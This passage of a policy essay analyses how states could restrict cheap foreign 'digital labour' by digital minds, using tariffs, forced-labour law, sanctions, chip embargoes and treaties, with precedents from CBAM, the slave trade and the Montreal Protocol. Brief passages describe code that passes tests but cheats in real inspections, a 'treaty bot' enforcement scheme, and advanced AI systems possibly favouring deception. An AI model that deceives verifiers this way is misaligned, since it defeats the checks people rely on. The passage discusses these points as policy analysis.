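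The European Union's AI Act covers foreign providers and professional users of an AI system if people in the Union use the system's output, wherever the computers are. Most of its duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect, and none of them protects digital workers, but a law on digital labour could apply as broadly. Enforcing it would be harder, because regulators can collect a fine from a foreign vendor only if it has assets or business in Europe. They would mostly have to put pressure on European customers, who know which vendor they paid but not how it treated the software.

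### Digital work inside goods

A tax on files and payments would miss the 100 hours of foreign design in the machine tool. The EU has had a similar problem with its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). CBAM, in operation since January 2026, charges importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other products for the emissions from making them, because European producers have to pay for theirs. Importers could avoid the charge by importing the same steel in a slightly more finished product. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports* describes a deal to close this gap by extending CBAM to 417 more kinds of goods from January 2028. The Council and the European Parliament reached the deal on 1 December 2026 but must still formally adopt it (Shah and Meijer, 2026, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*).

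The EU could keep the list to 417 because few products consist mainly of metal. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* reports that the chosen goods are on average almost 80% steel and aluminium, and that carbon costs must make up at least 5% of a product's total cost. A similar test for digital labour would cover almost every product. At $28 an hour, the charge on a $20 kettle that took three minutes of digital work would be $1.40, or 7% of its price. The charge on the machine tool would be $2,800, on a price of $1,200.

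Inspectors cannot tell from a finished machine how many hours of digital work went into it, whereas they can estimate the emissions from making a steel door by weighing the steel and checking how the mill operates. A manufacturer who used 100 hours of digital work but declares only 10 saves $2,520 in tariffs. The government could presume that all the work was digital unless the importer proved otherwise, but then a workshop with human designers and poor records would also have to pay the tariff.

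Work can also be routed through a third country to disguise its origin. A consultancy there could buy drawings from the permissive state at $2 an hour, have a local engineer check and sign them, and sell them as human work at $20. Customs rules generally assign a product to the country where it last underwent a substantial change, and whether a check and a signature qualify is debatable. The third country holds the records that would settle the question, but it profits from the trade and has no reason to share them. The restrictive state could close this route by charging for all uncertified work, whatever its declared origin, but its barrier would then apply to most of the world instead of one permissive state.

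### Rules about how a product was made

Forced-labour laws already exclude goods because of how the workers who made them were treated. The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, though until Congress changed the law in 2016, the ban exempted goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity. A later law presumes that anything made in China's Xinjiang region involves forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. The EU adopted its own ban in 2024, which will apply from December 2027.

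Extending these laws to digital minds would take new legislation. The laws cover goods, so they would miss services sent over a network. They also rely on a definition of forced labour as work that a person does under threat of a penalty and has not volunteered for. No country treats a digital mind as a person. Even if one did, the definition would exclude digital minds that volunteer. Hanson's contract lawyer agrees to the copying, and a vendor could train an AI agent never to object. A useful law would have to require rest or pay even if the worker agreed to go without.

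The EU's 2009 ban on seal products is a closer precedent because it depends on neither personhood nor consent. The EU adopted it largely because many Europeans thought the hunts cruel. Canada and Norway challenged it at the WTO, whose appeals body accepted in 2014 that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, although it objected to how the EU applied some of the exceptions. The WTO's rules on trade in services also allow measures to protect public morals. A state that made its own firms give digital minds rest might use this provision to defend a ban on work from abroad that broke the same rule. It might not need to prove that the minds have experiences, as long as its public sincerely objected. A tariff to protect human wages would be harder to defend, since trade agreements exist largely to limit how far governments can shield their producers from cheaper competition.

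Checking compliance is the greater difficulty. A vendor could run a European client's digital lawyer for eight hours and then work it for someone else for the other sixteen. Carbon regulators worry about a related trick called resource shuffling, in which producers send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the dirtier steel elsewhere, so total emissions stay the same. The December deal includes measures against resource shuffling. A permissive state whose workforce already included some rested copies could likewise assign them to European clients and leave the other copies' hours unchanged.

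### What a barrier leaves alone

A tariff or ban can slow the race to the bottom in human wages within one market. People who draft contracts or design tools for domestic clients keep their pay if the state also limits digital labour at home and the clients accept the cost. People who work for exporters get much less protection.

The tariff would do little for digital minds abroad. The foreign engineer would still compete with other copies and earn only its running cost. Vendors that lose a market may run fewer copies, which helps only if those copies' lives would not have been worth living. A duty that vendors could avoid by giving copies rest might do some good, but only for the copies that serve that market, and only if inspectors can monitor them 24 hours a day.

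A tariff or ban gives domestic firms less reason to demand the repeal of regulations, because they no longer lose home clients to foreign copies. It does not stop investors from moving their machines abroad, or the permissive state from outgrowing its rivals. Assadi does not list tariffs among the things that could stop competitive pressure, but they would fall under coordination between states if many governments used them together to enforce a treaty.

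### Large markets that export their rules

Defenders of border measures can reply that a large market's rules can also change how companies behave elsewhere. California's emissions limits changed cars in Germany, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford has described a similar "Brussels effect" of EU rules on companies around the world. One of her conditions is that companies apply a strict rule everywhere only if running one version of their business is cheaper or easier than running two. Carmakers often found that it was, but a vendor of digital workers probably would not. The vendor would have to pay for each copy's rest separately, and a copy serving Brazil could work without a break whatever the rules were for a copy serving France.

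The large market could require a vendor to rest all its copies, wherever their clients are. The vendor's costs would then be three times those of its rivals in every other country, and it would have good reason to split into two companies. To prevent this, the market would have to ban every vendor from a permissive state until that state adopted the rule.

CBAM applies gentler pressure. It deducts any carbon price that a producer has already paid at home, so a foreign government can collect the money instead of the EU. Similar terms for digital labour would give a permissive state a reason to tax the digital work it exports, but not to tax the work it uses at home or to pass any of the revenue on to the workers.

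How much a state would give up to keep its access to the large market depends on how fast it expects to grow. If sales to that market make up 10% of its output and it loses them all, an economy that doubles every 20 years needs about three years to make up the loss, while one that doubles every year needs about eight weeks. The eight-hour rule might cut its growth to a third for as long as the rule lasted. A government expecting a boom would therefore rather lose the market than accept the rule.

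Threatening to restrict market access is therefore most likely to persuade a permissive state when the rule costs little to follow, or early on, while the state still depends on foreign customers to pay for its machines. A state that can grow without those customers may still need foreign chips, but withholding chips is a different measure from refusing to buy digital work.

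## Sanctions, embargoes and force against permissive states

Other governments can exploit a permissive state's need for foreign chips, loans or fuel in two ways. Sanctions harm the state's economy in the hope that it will agree to limit digital labour in exchange for relief. An embargo withholds something the state needs to run digital workers, so it can run fewer of them whatever its laws allow.

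Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, distinguishes sanctions from strategic embargoes. He defines a sanction as cutting a country's trade to make its government change its political behaviour. A strategic embargo withholds specific critical goods to limit an opponent's military strength, and can succeed without changing anyone's mind. The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War aimed both to weaken the army and to make Germans demand peace. Pape judges that it succeeded in weakening the German war effort but failed as a sanction, because it produced no popular pressure to surrender and the government fought on until its military position was hopeless.

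A chip embargo could partly succeed in the same way. The permissive state might keep its laws but have only enough hardware to run a few thousand copies. Restrictive states might settle for that, because the threat to them is the size of the permissive economy, even though those copies would be no better off.

Either measure works only if the target buys much of what it needs from the countries cutting it off and cannot easily buy it elsewhere. The shortage must also hurt before the target can make a substitute. For sanctions to work, the government must mind the loss more than it values the policy, and a government that expects digital labour to make it rich and powerful will tolerate large losses.

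A sanctioned state can turn to other trading partners, as Russia has. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues estimate in *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* that Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey became cheaper. They say this may offset the effects of Western sanctions and could even leave Russia better off.

### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, compiled the best-known record of sanctions, covering 174 episodes from 1914 to 2000. They rated each outcome from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two ratings and counted a score of 9 or more as a success. Sanctions can therefore count as successful when they contributed only modestly to a goal that the government only partly achieved. They met this standard in 34% of 204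 observations, which outnumber the episodes because some episodes had several targets or phases.

Sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases when the aim was modest, such as the release of a political prisoner, and in 30% when it was a major change of policy. A limit on digital labour that cost almost nothing might count as modest, but the eight-hour rule, which could cut a state's growth by two-thirds, would not. Sanctions that achieved a major change cost the target 5.5% of its national output on average, compared with 0.7% for those that failed. An economy that doubles every year would recover even the larger loss in a month.

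Pape reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 episodes in an earlier edition and accepted only 5. He argues that force settled 18 of the others and that in 8 the target made no meaningful concession. He reclassifies another 6, mostly as trade disputes, and considers the remaining 3 indeterminate. Of the 40 targets, Iran after 1951 and Rhodesia after 1965 lost the most, at 14.3% and 13% of national output. According to Pape, an American-sponsored coup removed Iran's prime minister, and a guerrilla war ended white rule in Rhodesia after a decade in which sanctions had little effect on the economy.

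The two counts differ mainly because Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, whereas Pape credits them only if nothing else, such as an invasion, explains the outcome better. Pape also re-examined only the successes, so his recount could only lower the rate. The 34% is somewhat encouraging for a coalition ready to back its sanctions with force, but one that hopes to avoid force should give more weight to Pape's 5 cases in 115.

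Pape explains the failures of sanctions partly by nationalism, which makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners. Governments also find substitutes, and unpopular rulers shift the burden onto opponents or people without political rights. In a permissive state, digital workers would be the obvious group to bear it. A government under sanctions could take away whatever rest they had left, so sanctions meant to protect them might make their lives worse.

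Larger collections of cases give similar success rates. The Global Sanctions Data Base holds 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, according to Yalcin and colleagues. The New York Times (2022) reported that governments had completely achieved their aims 35% of the time, though two of the database's compilers cautioned that such judgements are partly subjective. Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues found in *The global sanctions data base* that the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell. Even so, the number of sanctions programmes rose from about 200 to about 600 in the decade to 2023, according to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2025) in *Economic Sanctions*.

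The 35% covers only sanctions that governments imposed, so it leaves out threats that succeeded without them. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, collected 1,412 cases, including 567 in which governments only threatened sanctions. Morgan (2025), in *Sanction threats*, concludes that sanctions appear much more useful at the threat stage. However, nearly half of the 1,412 cases were purely about trade. Pape would exclude those because a government in a trade dispute only has to decide which choice will make it richer.

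A threat that worked would suit the problem of digital labour well, because it could take effect before the permissive state had grown. But it also warns a determined government, giving it a chance to stockpile chips.

### Withholding advanced chips

Every digital worker needs hardware, and the most advanced hardware comes from very few places. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run large AI models. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using memory that comes mostly from South Korea and lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. American and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment. The United States also claims the right to control many chips made abroad, on the grounds that their makers use American technology.

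In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia responded with slower chips that fell just inside the limits, and a year later the US government restricted exports of those too. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, and in December 2024 the United States added advanced memory to its export restrictions.

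The policy then loosened, and little more than three years after the embargo began, part of it worked more like a tax. In April 2025 the American government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, but within months it agreed to license them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal.

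Some chips reached China illegally, though nobody knows how many. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a single Nvidia H100 may do about as much computation as a human brain. On that rough comparison, 5,000 chips could equip a research laboratory but not a national workforce. An AI agent may need much less computation than a brain, in which case smuggling would matter more.

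China has also tried to make its own chips. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced a fairly advanced phone chip for Huawei using older lithography machines, and Huawei now sells AI chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's products, which gave domestic chipmakers more customers. An embargo also gives them more customers, because it removes their best foreign competitor.

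The effect on Chinese AI is harder to judge. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said it had trained the model it released in December 2024 on about 2,000 of the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the first rules. So a laboratory can build a strong model with fairly few chips. But DeepSeek's founder had complained that the company lacked advanced chips, not money, and nobody can know what it would have built with unrestricted access to them. Digital labour may be more vulnerable to an embargo than research is, because a company trains a model once but needs computing power for every extra copy for as long as that copy works.

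The controls were meant to hold back China's military and its AI industry, not to limit digital labour, and the United States set no limits on digital workers at home. China could not have ended the controls by passing a labour law. The case is therefore evidence about whether a few countries can keep an important input from a rival, but not about whether a government would give up its digital workforce to get that input back. China is also an unusually hard target. A small state without a chip industry would have much more trouble replacing what it had lost.

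Countries that lead in a technology may have selfish reasons to impose an embargo. *International Cooperation in an Age of Technological Competition* (Garcia-Macia and Goyal, 2021) models digital industries and finds that a leader can gain by banning exports to a challenger whose technology is improving faster, because the challenger might otherwise learn from the imports and take over the world market. A leader whose technology is improving faster than the challenger's has no such reason, because it will win anyway. If this is right, chip-producing countries might cut off a booming permissive state even if they did not care about digital minds. They might also refuse chips to a restrictive state that was catching up, for the same reason.

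Garcia-Macia and Goyal also argue that the challenger cannot deter an export ban by retaliating in the same industry, because it has little left there to retaliate with. They acknowledge that the conflict could spread to other industries, as it did in 2025 when China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers elsewhere need for magnets and electronics. That autumn the two governments suspended some of their newest restrictions for a year. A permissive state that controlled something equally scarce could bargain in the same way.

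### How much time an embargo buys

In the cases Hufbauer and colleagues compiled, sanctions that worked lasted 4.4 years on average, and those that failed lasted 8.4. In 4.4 years, a permissive state that doubled its output every year could go from 1% of world output to about 15%, and one that doubled every month would have overtaken everyone else long before then. Even optimists about sanctions have not claimed that they work fast enough to stop the second state. Pape recalls that in December 1990 Hufbauer and Schott told the US Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait. They said history suggested a wait of one to two years, but the United States and its allies went to war the next month.

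An embargo can take effect sooner, because a state that cannot get new machines stops growing at once. The slowdown depends on how many machines the state can make itself. Suppose its stock of machines normally doubles every year, and a quarter of the existing machines wear out each year. For every 100 machines it has, it must add 125 to reach 200. If it makes half of those at home and the embargo stops the rest, it ends the year with 75 old machines and 62.5 new ones, a gain of 37.5%.

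In the table, output grows in proportion to the number of machines, the state starts with 1% of world output, and the rest of the world's output doubles every 20 years.

| Share of new machines made at home | Growth under the embargo | Time to match the rest of the world combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | −25% a year | never |
| 20% | 0% | never |
| 30% | 12.5% a year | about 55 years |
| 50% | 37.5% a year | about 16 years |
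| 80% | 75% a year | about 9 years |
| All | 100% a year | about 7 years |

An embargo completely stops a state that makes a fifth of its own machines, but it delays a state that makes four-fifths of them by less than two years. A state under embargo would also build factories. If it took three years to raise its share from a fifth to a half, the embargo would stop it for at most three years and slow it after that.

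Countries that supply a single part can have more leverage than the table suggests, because a chip plant that lacks even one essential input can't make chips. ASML's human engineers took more than 20 years to turn its most advanced kind of lithography from a research programme into a machine for mass production. If a coalition withheld those machines, a state with millions of digital engineers might develop its own much faster, although experiments and construction would still take a while.

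An economy that could copy all its own components, like the one described in the introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview, would need nothing from abroad except perhaps raw materials. A coalition therefore has the most leverage before the boom begins, when the permissive state has few digital workers and makes few of its own machines. To use that leverage, the coalition would have to act against a country that was not yet a threat.

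### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Without a world government, Britain once changed how other countries treated workers. Its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, which lasted from 1807 to 1867, was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*.

Britain had a lot to lose by giving up the slave trade. Its ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. When it gave up the trade, merchants from other countries took over. British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in 35 years, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar had fallen to 15%. Permissive states outgrew the restrictive one in this industry, much as Bostrom's argument would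 predict.

Kaufmann and Pape put the total cost to Britain at 1.78% of national income a year for 60 years, and estimate that about 5,000 Britons died, mainly of disease. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national output in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts accounted for only 0.05 percentage points of Britain's cost. Nearly all the rest was lost trade, higher sugar prices, lost customs revenue and compensation to planters. Much of this estimate depends on what Britain would have earned if it had stayed in the trade, which nobody can know. Still, it suggests that forcing others to comply cost Britain much less than keeping the rule while they broke it.

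The Royal Navy's patrols alone did not end the slave trade. At their peak they occupied more than 14% of the fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), and they captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But slavers could sail under the flag of a country that had not agreed to British searches. Between 1811 and 1850, ships still carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic every decade.

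The slave trade collapsed when the buying countries stopped importing slaves. Brazil, by then the largest market, began enforcing its ban in 1850, the year of a short war with Britain. Cuba did so in 1867, also under British pressure. France had freed its slaves in 1848 by its own decision. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80% of the trade. That figure counts Brazil's decision as a result of British coercion, and it would be much lower if Brazil had acted mainly for its own reasons.

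Law and opinion also changed during the campaign. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes decades of negotiation that produced one of the first international treaty regimes, with force as one means of enforcing it. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the campaign that liberal states should use force sparingly and reconsider the alternatives, though it does not expect those to be easy solutions either.

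The campaign shows that one determined power can impose a costly rule on others, but it succeeded under conditions that might not hold for digital labour. It took 60 years, longer than a permissive state would need to overtake the rest of the world in all but the slowest of the growth scenarios considered earlier. Britain could also fall behind in sugar without much harm to its economy. The West Indian crop was worth about 4% of national income in 1805–1806, and Britain's industrial economy kept growing without it. A state that limited digital labour, by contrast, might slow its whole economy.

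Enforcement would differ too. A naval officer could board a ship and see whether it carried slaves, but a permissive state can copy digital workers within its own borders. The nearest equivalent to a slave ship is a shipment of chips. Inspectors can count the chips, but they cannot see how the buyer will treat the minds that run on them. Britain's success was also limited to the slave trade, and slavery itself remained legal in Cuba until 1886 and in Brazil until 1888.

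Kaufmann and Pape doubt that many countries would repeat the effort. They argue that British abolitionists cared less about distant foreigners than about ridding their own society of sin and corruption, and that they won because mainstream politicians sometimes needed their votes. They suggest that concern for foreigners alone is almost never enough to make a society sacrifice so much. Concern for foreign software would presumably be even weaker while people disagree about whether it feels anything. A campaign against permissive states would be more likely to begin in a country that had already fought over digital workers at home, or that feared for its own wages and security.

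### Force and the power to use it

Force can work much faster than economic pressure. India conquered Hyderabad in four days in 1948, a case that Pape removes from the list of successful sanctions. Even in Hufbauer and colleagues' record, sanctions against hostile countries succeeded only 19% of the time, and 7 of the 9 successes involved military force or the threat of it.

Large data centres are fairly easy targets because they are hard to hide and need a lot of power. Destroying them would set a permissive state back until it rebuilt them, but backups elsewhere could preserve its trained digital workers. If digital minds have experiences, the attack might also kill some of the minds it was meant to protect. A blockade could harm humans more. Pape writes that Nigeria's blockade of Biafra starved 2 million people and had little effect on the war's outcome. A state with nuclear weapons could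 probably deter either kind of attack.

Sanctions and embargoes against a large permissive state also need many countries to take part. Hufbauer and colleagues found that cooperation made little difference when the aim was modest, but when the aim was a major change of policy, successful sanctions had more cooperation than failed ones. However, coalitions take time to assemble, and their members tend to weaken the measures to reach agreement. The UN embargo against Iraq in 1990 was quick and almost universal, but by 1999 the coalition behind it was breaking up. Sabatini and Isard (2025) still find gaps in coordination among the governments that impose sanctions.

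One powerful outsider can undo much of the effect of sanctions. Sanctions episodes lasted more than 13 years on average when another major power helped the target, compared with under 6 when none did. A permissive state could reward a helper generously with cheap digital work and high returns on investment.

A single dominant power could avoid some of these difficulties by acting alone or pressuring its allies. The United States is currently closest to that position. It was the main sanctioning country in 48% of the cases Morgan and colleagues collected, and its chip controls reach factories in other countries. But it needs the Dutch to withhold lithography machines, and Hufbauer and colleagues warn that American attempts to force allies into sanctions have been costly and have never worked.

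Suppose a country no longer needed help from others and could cut any of them off from the machines on which growth depended. It could then stop rivals from becoming strong enough to challenge it, which is one of the two powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton. If it also used that position to set rules for digital labour everywhere, it would be close to having the second power. No one could impose sanctions on it, so the rules would last only as long as its own government wanted them.

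## Treaties and clubs of sovereign states

If no country is strong enough to impose limits on digital labour, a group of countries might still agree to them. Assadi calls this strong multilateral coordination. The members remain sovereign, so no higher authority can force them to keep the agreement. If such coordination works, a world government is unnecessary, which makes it the main alternative to Bostrom's singleton.

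Assadi draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share resources that anyone could overuse. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overuse with a system they monitored and enforced themselves. They limited the number of licences and divided the fishing ground into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so nobody was stuck with a poor one. Their system contradicted the ecologist Garrett Hardin's assumption that only a state could prevent overuse, either by managing the resource or by enforcing property rights.

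Breaking a treaty on digital labour could be harder to detect than cheating in Alanya, because a state could do it inside a locked building, while a fisher had to sit in a boat on a spot that was someone else's that day. A fisher also could not become powerful enough to defy the whole town through a few illegal catches, whereas a permissive state might outgrow everyone who could punish it.

### When keeping a promise pays

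A simple repeated game shows how much these two differences matter. Suppose a state earns 3 in each period if everyone keeps the limit, and 5 if it secretly breaks the limit while the others keep it. Once the others find out, they punish it, and it earns 1 in every later period. A payoff one period away is worth d times as much to the government as the same payoff today. The discount factor d lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for governments that are impatient or expect to lose office.

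A state that keeps the limit for ever receives 3/(1 − d) in total. If the others need L periods to detect cheating, a cheater receives 5 for L periods and 1 from then on, which is worth

[5(1 − d^L) + d^L] / (1 − d)

Keeping the limit is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^L, or

d^L ≥ 0.5

A government will keep the limit only if its discount factor, d, is at least 0.5 when the others would detect a breach after one period, or at least 0.89 when they would take six. If a period is a year, a government with a discount factor of 0.9 will keep the limit as long as the others would detect a breach within about six and a half years. A government that sees a 25% chance of losing power each year has a discount factor of at most 0.75, so it will keep the limit only if they would detect a breach within about two years and five months.

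These conditions are not demanding, but they assume that punishment always works. If punishment leaves the cheater with a payoff of p instead of 1, the condition becomes d^L ≥ 2/(5 − p).

| Cheater's payoff after punishment | Lowest d if detection takes 1 period | Lowest d if detection takes 6 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 3 or more | none | none |

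If a state can do as well after being punished for cheating as it did under the treaty, it will cheat at any discount factor below 1. A state whose economy doubles every month is 64 times as large after six months, and sanctions that would have crippled it at the start may no longer hurt. If it escapes punishment and keeps earning 5, patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient government puts more value on the long period of dominance that follows.

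Punishing a cheater can also harm the states that do it. Nordhaus (2015) notes in *Climate Clubs* that repeated games can sustain cooperation among patient countries, but that this is difficult with large numbers of countries. Each country would rather leave the punishing to others, and once a cheater offers to talk, they may all prefer to forgive it. A state that expects to be forgiven has little reason to fear punishment under the treaty.

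### Private information and weak commitment

Assadi takes two further obstacles from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states fight wars when a settlement would spare both of them the damage.

One obstacle is private information. Two states that agreed on who would probably win a war could divide the spoils accordingly without fighting, but each has reasons to hide its strength. The United States, for example, might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing how to destroy them. In talks on digital labour, a state might conceal how many digital workers it could run or how much growth it would lose under a limit, and the others would not know how large a concession to offer.

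The other is weak commitment. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and settle by giving it 60% of the disputed resources. Those resources make it stronger, so it may soon demand more, and the second country may therefore prefer to fight now. A restrictive state that paid a permissive neighbour to slow down would face the same risk if the neighbour spent the money on machines.

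Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that could strengthen commitments: countries that sign an environmental treaty would place large sums in escrow and lose them if they broke it. A deposit can deter even a state that would escape every other punishment, but it has to be very large. In the game above, a cheater that goes on earning 5 forever gains 2 in every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth 20. If the cheater loses its deposit one period later, the deposit has to be about 22, more than seven times what it earns in a period under the treaty. If the payoffs stand for annual national output, the state would have to deposit more than seven years' output.

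Somebody also has to hold the deposits, and the holder may be a party to the dispute. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its central bank kept roughly $300 billion of its reserves in Western countries and their allies, which then froze the money. The risk of losing access to it did not prevent the invasion, but this is weak evidence against deposits, because Russia had never agreed to forfeit the money and may not have expected the freeze. Decentralised cryptographic escrow might avoid relying on such a holder. Assadi says criminals are its main users today, but thinks it might become robust enough for states.

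Assadi takes a more speculative idea from Bostrom and Shulman, in which rival states together build robots that enforce their agreement automatically. Such a "treaty bot" might cut the power to any data centre that ran too many copies. Each state would have to be sure that the others had hidden nothing in the design, and the Underhanded C Contest suggests how difficult this would be. The contest invites programmers to write code that looks harmless to expert judges but does something malicious. In 2015 the task was a program for nuclear arms inspectors who needed to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning its secrets. The winning program behaved properly in tests, but during an actual inspection it changed the amount of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes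 while keeping its weapons. The trick might not have worked in a language that allows mathematical proofs about programs, but people can still misunderstand what a correct proof covers.

Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to solve the commitment problem by showing each other their code and rewriting themselves so that they have to keep their promises. Assadi is not convinced, because if these systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be as opaque to them as our brains are to us, and future technology may favour deception over openness. If enforcement machines worked well enough to overpower any member, the alliance would be close to the permanent kind that Bostrom counts as a singleton.

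### What held countries to the Montreal Protocol

Assadi's main example of success among states is the campaign against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams that destroy the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998, and to freeze the main halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, at 1986 levels. They later agreed to phase these chemicals out. By 1993 world production and consumption of CFCs and halons had fallen by about 60%, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The protocol had 163 members by 1997 and now includes every member of the United Nations.

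Members stopped buying the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-members of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing both its suppliers and its customers, unless it could show that it was meeting the limits anyway. The penalty grew with every country that joined. The policy researcher Duncan Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about the aim of these restrictions. Some stressed participation, while others mainly wanted to stop industry from moving to non-members. Negotiators of a treaty on digital labour would have the same two concerns.

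South Korea shows how the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions worked. In 1990 the country made 52% of the controlled chemicals it used, up from 36% in 1989, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, mostly made with CFCs, and the protocol provided for possible bans on such goods. It joined in 1992. The OECD attributes this decision partly to the trade measures and partly to other factors, including financial help, new technology and public concern about the ozone layer.

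Threats were not enough for India and China, which held nearly 40% of the world's population and said they would join only if they received adequate funding. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. It began with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to be added when India and China joined. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply. A digital labour treaty could offer similar payments, but a state that expected to multiply its output many times over would ask for far more.

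It also helped that the rule turned out to be cheap to follow. In 1987 American industries sold $28 billion worth of goods and services that involved CFCs, and insisted there were no affordable alternatives. Companies then found substitutes faster than expected, and some saved money. American consumers were soon saving an estimated $165 million a year on aerosols that used other propellants. By contrast, nobody knows of a substitute for digital labour that would let a restrictive state grow as fast as a permissive one.

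When someone did cheat, other countries had time to respond. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years. Air samples from South Korea and Japan later pointed to eastern China as a major source, the Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions fell. In the terms of the game, L was about five years. That delay was tolerable because illegal foam production does not make a country too powerful to punish. By contrast, a permissive state that doubled its output every year would be producing 32 times as much after five years.

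One of Montreal's failures also bears on digital labour. The members had planned to consider banning goods that non-members made with the chemicals but that no longer contained them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 their technical panel advised against a ban because detecting traces of the chemicals would be very expensive and sometimes impossible, and the members dropped the idea. South Korea had joined a year earlier, partly because of the threat of such a ban. A machine tool designed by digital engineers would be similarly hard to identify, so a treaty on digital labour would have the same reason to control the main input, computing hardware, rather than the finished goods.

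### Climate clubs and the price of staying out

Nordhaus studied greenhouse gas emissions, a problem more like digital labour in that the rule is expensive and every country benefits from the others' restraint. In his simplest model, a country acting alone counts only the damage it does to itself, so it sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the best price for the world. Given the actual sizes of national economies, the average price is about 12% of the best price for the world.

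Voluntary coalitions do little better. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit of restraint by any country is worth 1 to every country, and making q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone makes one unit. Four countries acting together make four units each, because each unit now benefits four members. Total restraint is then 22, and each member gets 14 after subtracting its cost of 8. If one leaves, the other three cut back to three units each and total restraint falls to 16, but the leaver's cost is only 0.5, so it gets 15.5 and is better off leaving. A pair is stable because each member gets 10 together and 9.5 apart. In Nordhaus's model, stable coalitions have two or three members however many countries there are, a result he calls the "small coalition paradox".

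His remedy is a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He calls the tariff an external penalty because it is tied to trade rather than emissions. In his simulations, no ambitious coalition is stable without such penalties, but a relatively low tariff draws most countries in if the target carbon price is no higher than $50 per ton of carbon dioxide. The club is an idealised model, and no group of countries has yet formed one with such a tariff.

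The result gives some hope that mild limits on digital labour could hold, but not severe ones. If a country sells a tenth of its output to the club, a 5% tariff costs it at most about 0.5% of its output a year. If its economy could double every year, the eight-hour rule from the earlier example, which might cut growth to a third, would leave it 37% smaller after one year than it would be without the rule. A rule that slowed growth by just a hundredth would leave it 0.7% smaller after the first year, and the loss would keep accumulating. The club could raise its tariff enough to outweigh the loss from the milder rule for a year or two, but its own consumers would also pay more. No tariff on a tenth of a country's output could outweigh a 37% loss.

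### A tax that others collect if you do not

The global minimum tax on companies avoids one weakness of Nordhaus's club, because the states that enforce it gain money by doing so. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay at least 15% on their profits wherever they earn them. If a company makes $100 million in a tax haven that charges 5%, its home country can collect the $10 million needed to reach 15%. If the home country doesn't, a backup rule lets other countries where the company operates collect it. The haven then has little reason to keep its rate low, because the agreement lets it collect the full 15% first, and whatever it leaves uncollected can go to other countries.

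A similar rule could reduce the pressure to loosen limits on digital labour. In the earlier example, an hour of a digital lawyer's work costs $1.09 with rest and $0.36 without. If a company based in a restrictive state ran lawyers abroad without rest, its home government could charge it the 73-cent difference for each hour, and the company would save nothing by moving them. But the lawyers abroad would still get no rest, and the rule would not affect companies that were based in the permissive state and did not operate in the members' territory.

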